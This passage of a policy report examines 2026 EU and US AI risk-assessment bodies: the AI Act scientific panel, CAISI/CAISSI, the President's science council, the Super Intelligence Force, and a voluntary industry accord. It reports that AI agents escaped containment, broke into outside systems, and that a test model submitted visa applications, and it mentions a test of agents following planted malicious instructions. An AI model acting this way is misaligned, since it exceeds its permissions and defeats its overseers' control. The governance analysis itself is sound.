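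The EPA wanted to act on Alar, but its panel in effect stopped it by rejecting the evidence. The EU's panel can press a reluctant Commission to act, but it has no comparable way to prevent action, because the Commission can open an investigation without an alert from the panel.

The panel's work depends heavily on the information it can get. Under the Act, members may use information they have gathered themselves, but few outsiders can study a model before its release. Companies' safety documents go to the AI Office, and panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality before they start work. If officials share little with them, the panel will learn about dangers mostly from press reports and company announcements.

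### The panel's first months

The panel's first urgent subject was loss of control. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Members discussed the incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves.

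The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Act allows fines for false or incomplete answers to a formal request, so the panel's questions can carry more weight than the recommendations in most advisory reports.

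It is hard to tell how much the panel added. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in the summer, and the AI Office would almost certainly have written to both companies without outside help. The panel may have made the questions more precise. A specialist might have suggested asking for "all instances", not just those already in the news, but the Commission has not said who proposed that wording.

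On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it wanted scientific advice, and invited members to propose others. The members then planned their early work on evaluations, cyber risk, CBRN risks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation together with sociotechnical risks. These headings are nearly the same as those in the 2025 tender. Discrimination is on the panel's agenda, but under the same heading as manipulation.

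The Commission had announced no qualified alert by then, but this is weak evidence that the panel was satisfied with the models on the market. The panel had existed for less than six months, and the incidents that most worried it were already public. An alert would be more useful for a danger that the AI Office had missed or did not want to pursue.

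## 2025 to 2026: the White House changes who assesses AI risk

The White House brought AI assessment closer to the President while the European Commission was recruiting 60 independent experts to warn it about dangerous models. In 2026, White House officials stopped the government's main testing centre from publishing results. Trump also appointed a science council made up mostly of technology executives and investors, and in October a new task force chose that council to report on AI risk.

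### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's NIST, in November 2023. Its staff tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They had no power to block a release.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The staff would now focus on risks the department considered demonstrable, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They would also examine foreign AI systems, serve as the industry's main contact in government, and help resist foreign rules the administration considered too burdensome for American companies. That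 last task is advocacy, which is hard to reconcile with testing the same companies' products.

That September, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The finding was useful to anyone choosing a model, but it also suited the Commerce Department, which wanted customers to buy American. One comparison can't show whether CAISI would have publicised an embarrassing result about an American model as readily.

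In an executive order of 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. CAISI therefore took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, so foreign readers could easily misunderstand a federal report on the risks of "SI", which may be about today's chatbots and agents.

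The centre's budget is only about $10 million a year, and its director has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his start. Some officials thought the real reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was running the centre as acting director.

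### The halt in published assessments

In May 2026 White House officials made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that asked companies to submit new models for review. The order also commits the government to working with companies to protect information systems (Federal Register, 2026). A national security memorandum followed within days. Its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

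In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) took the two directives as a sign that the administration was becoming more careful about AI. The change did not strengthen the existing testers. The following week, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government.

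The Journal's anonymous sources described a struggle over who would assess new models. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing role and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI wanted CAISI to keep its powers and get more money. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, warned that overzealous testing by anybody could slow the release of new models.

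CAISI had to stop publishing altogether. Officials had presented the halt as temporary, but it was still in force five months later. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a precise account of how a model broke into a network may help attackers, and a developer may share an unreleased model only in confidence. But these are reasons to remove details from a report, not to withhold every report.

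Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The lack of reports slows the development of better tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for checking how safely agents behave. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. A public testing centre could publish methods for catching such mistakes, for other governments and companies to use.

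### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. According to CNA's summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. The White House removed the centre's new director at about that time. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

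The Associated Press gave a similar account on 8 November, in a story La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former government officials said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts probably describe the same arrangement, but neither makes clear how many staff it covers. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

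Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury a finding that embarrasses the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, saw a wider effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that the executive decides, often in secret. He thought this would overshadow the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

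Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. This is plausible because a small unit inside a large department can easily be ignored, whereas the British institute could write directly to the Prime Minister.

The centre was never fully independent. Even before the reported move, the Commerce Department had not protected the centre's director in April or its publications in June. Both predictions could come true, with officials paying more attention to the centre's findings while the public sees none of them. So far the evidence for a loss is stronger. The public reports have stopped, and by early November the centre still had the same budget and no permanent director. When the White House wanted a report on AI risk, its task force commissioned one from the President's science council.

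### The President's science council

Most presidents since Eisenhower have had a panel of outside science advisers. Trump established the current one, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, by executive order in January 2025 but did not appoint its first members until 25 March 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). Kratsios and Sacks are the co-chairs. Most of the 13 other initial members came from business.

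| Main occupation | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Founder or senior executive of a large technology company | 7 | Sergey Brin (Google), Safra Catz and Larry Ellison (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
| Technology investor | 3 | Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam, David Friedberg |
| Head of an energy company | 2 | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
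| University scientist | 1 | John Martinis, a physicist |

President Biden's council began in 2021 with 30 members. About two-thirds worked at universities, and about six worked for companies, including Su and senior staff from Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. On the new council, even Martinis has co-founded a quantum-computing company. Trump's order allows up to 24 members, so he could still add academics or safety researchers.

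The conflicts of interest are unusually direct. Google, Meta and Nvidia, which Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang founded, all signed the White House's safety accord in September. The council will assess "model control and accountability", so Brin and Zuckerberg will be assessing their own companies' models. Many of the models run on chips from Nvidia and AMD, servers from Dell and computing capacity from Oracle. Oklo and Commonwealth Fusion hope to supply power to data centres. Nearly all these people would lose money if the council found that developers should slow down.

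Federal law only partly protects against conflicts of interest. Members who serve as special government employees generally may not work on a specific matter that affects their finances, but a report on AI policy may be too broad to count as one. An exemption lets committee members take part when their outside job creates the conflict and the matter affects their whole industry. The exemption does not cover shares, which make up most of these founders' wealth, but officials can grant waivers. The council could state in its report what each member owned and which chapters each took no part in.

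Executives do know things that a risk assessment needs, such as what their companies' unreleased models do, how well the companies protect the weights, and which controls would work at scale. Biden's council used this knowledge in a 2024 report on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack, whose two leaders came from Microsoft and Google. Companies may also find it harder to dismiss a warning from Huang or Zuckerberg than one from a professor. Similarly, Fei-Fei Li's part in the California report made disclosure rules harder to attack.

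But Biden's council had plenty of academics who could challenge those two executives, while the present one has few people who could do the same. None of its first 13 members is known mainly for research on AI safety or biological weapons, both central to the report. The council may fill the gap by consulting specialists. It comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so its full meetings should normally be public. CAISI's testers would be an obvious source of evidence, but officials have not said whether the testers will contribute or whether their evidence will be made public.

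### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

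Politico obtained the task force's charter, which N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* summarises in detail in Croatian. The Force must recommend ways for government and companies to prepare for threats to the country, covering finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, with special attention to biosecurity and the water supply. It must also review how AI laboratories tell the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Wiles can extend the Force's life or hand its functions to an agency.

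The Force must also write a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models and, as another danger, the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Clayton set out the same priorities in a Wall Street Journal interview, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, saying, "The risk of not being first is high." Congress gave a similar starting point in 2018 to the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended few limits on AI. The charter also makes the laboratories ultimately responsible for the risks of their models. Bessent, a member of the Force, had taken that position in public and called industry leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

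The Force has 120 days, but the first press reports did not say when that period began. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reports that it began on Thursday 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) gives the same starting point. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would give 1 February.

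At that meeting the Force decided to commission the council's report on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning uses that can be either civilian or military
- model control and accountability

These subjects were on the policy agenda before they reached the council. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. Anthropic had also reported that scientists in foreign states had used its models for research on dangerous pathogens. In August the administration had started a programme to protect water plants after a series of cyberattacks. The council can still influence which remedies officials consider and how urgent each danger seems to them.

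The White House has not explained how the council's report relates to the one the Force must write, and it has not set a public deadline for the council. If Clayton's staff plan to use the council's findings, they will need them well before 12 February. The council would then have had less than four months. Gladstone spent thirteen months on the same subject, though the UN panel produced a preliminary report in less than four.

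Three people connect the bodies involved. Kratsios co-chairs the council and, according to The Information, helps manage CAISSI. Cairncross also helps manage CAISSI and runs the working group on the accord with Clayton. Sacks co-chairs the council and advises the Force that commissioned its report. This overlap may speed things up, but it leaves few people who can tell the White House that its assessors are wrong. It is more troubling than Yoshua Bengio's seats on two panels because Kratsios and Cairncross are also responsible for the administration's policy.

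The Force can deliberate in private because its members are federal officials. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part as outsiders. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, the D.C. Circuit held that outsiders do not turn such a group into an advisory committee unless they have a vote or a veto.

Democratic Representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubted that the Force would achieve much. Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A strategy that rests only on presidential authority can end with a change of president, as when Trump revoked Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office.

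### What the three areas leave out

The council can interpret "model control and accountability" broadly. On an ordinary reading, though, its mandate omits most of the present harms that critics said the Bletchley summit also left out. Other federal bodies handle some of them.

| Risk outside the three areas | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Fraud and other criminal misuse | Justice Department task force |
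| Harm to consumers | Planned committee of the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies |
| Civil liberties | The Force's own report |
| Market concentration | The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, under existing law |
| Discrimination | Civil-rights agencies, under existing law |
| Job losses | On paper, the National AI Advisory Committee |
| Electricity prices and water use | No assessor, but a voluntary industry pledge on power costs |
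| False information and political manipulation | Apparently nobody |

The new Justice Department task force coordinates civil and criminal cases and suggests which threats to prioritize, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. It absorbed the staff and open cases of a task force the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws. The same team may therefore prosecute AI-assisted fraud and sue states that regulate AI developers.

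NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported the White House's account of the first meeting, which mentions the committee on consumer protection. The task force also promised to consult consumer and civil-liberties groups.

Most of the bodies in the table enforce the law. A prosecutor can show that someone used AI to commit fraud, but convictions alone aren't enough to tell how common the fraud is or whether it is increasing. The National AI Advisory Committee could study jobs or discrimination, but it appears to be dormant. A President who reads the council's report next to a list of court cases will have estimates for some risks and only examples for others. The risks with estimates will probably look more serious.

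Kupor said in October that the industry should simply deal with the energy and water demands of data centres. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* recounts that seven large technology companies had promised in March to pay for the generation and infrastructure their data centres need. That pledge isn't binding. Data centres' energy and water use was perhaps the AI issue that voters felt most directly, and no federal panel was studying it when the midterm campaign began.

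### The accord and its auditors

The administration chose its main remedy before commissioning either report. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the computing that AI runs on, were not among the six. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court.

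According to iDNES.cz (2026), each signatory promised to monitor its models with internal controls, create a team to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to supervise the team. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also agreed to try to stop their tools from hacking into or entering technical systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

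Checking whether a model behaves as its designers intended is a sensible response to the summer's break-ins, when agents did things nobody had asked them to do, but it is a poor test for other dangers. A model that works exactly as designed could still help a biologist who intends harm, or replace thousands of clerks.

The auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they assess pay them. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they follow public accounting standards, and since 2002 an American regulator has inspected those who audit listed companies. AI auditors have no agreed standards yet and no such regulator. Leading AI companies already use outside evaluators, but the Associated Press pointed out that the companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them.

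Kupor suggested in a CNBC interview on 12 October that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. He did not say who would verify the audits. CAISI has the most relevant staff, but $10 million a year would be a small budget for checking six of the world's richest companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing still plays when companies are hiring their own evaluators.

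The Force also wants companies to report failures promptly. In the week of its first meeting, its four leaders warned developers that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. According to Stan, the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to send the government early warnings. It is unclear whether reporting will become compulsory. The charter reportedly raises that possibility, but the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

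On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the six companies and set the first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim to" hold the board committee's first meeting, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

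The last of those dates falls 12 days before the Force's deadline, so the companies should have most of the remedy in place before officials receive the risk assessment. In the Red Book's terms, risk management is coming before risk assessment. That may be reasonable after a summer of break-ins, because audits are useful whatever the report concludes. But this sequence gives the council and the Force a reason to endorse a policy the President has already announced, which Boswell would call a substantiating use of expertise.

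Neither the companies nor the White House seems to have named the auditors or said whether anyone outside the companies will read their findings. The council and the Force have not promised to publish their reports either.

In the statement about the 3 December meeting, the White House also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." This assessment matters because cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. The White House does not appear to have published the evidence for it or said who made it.
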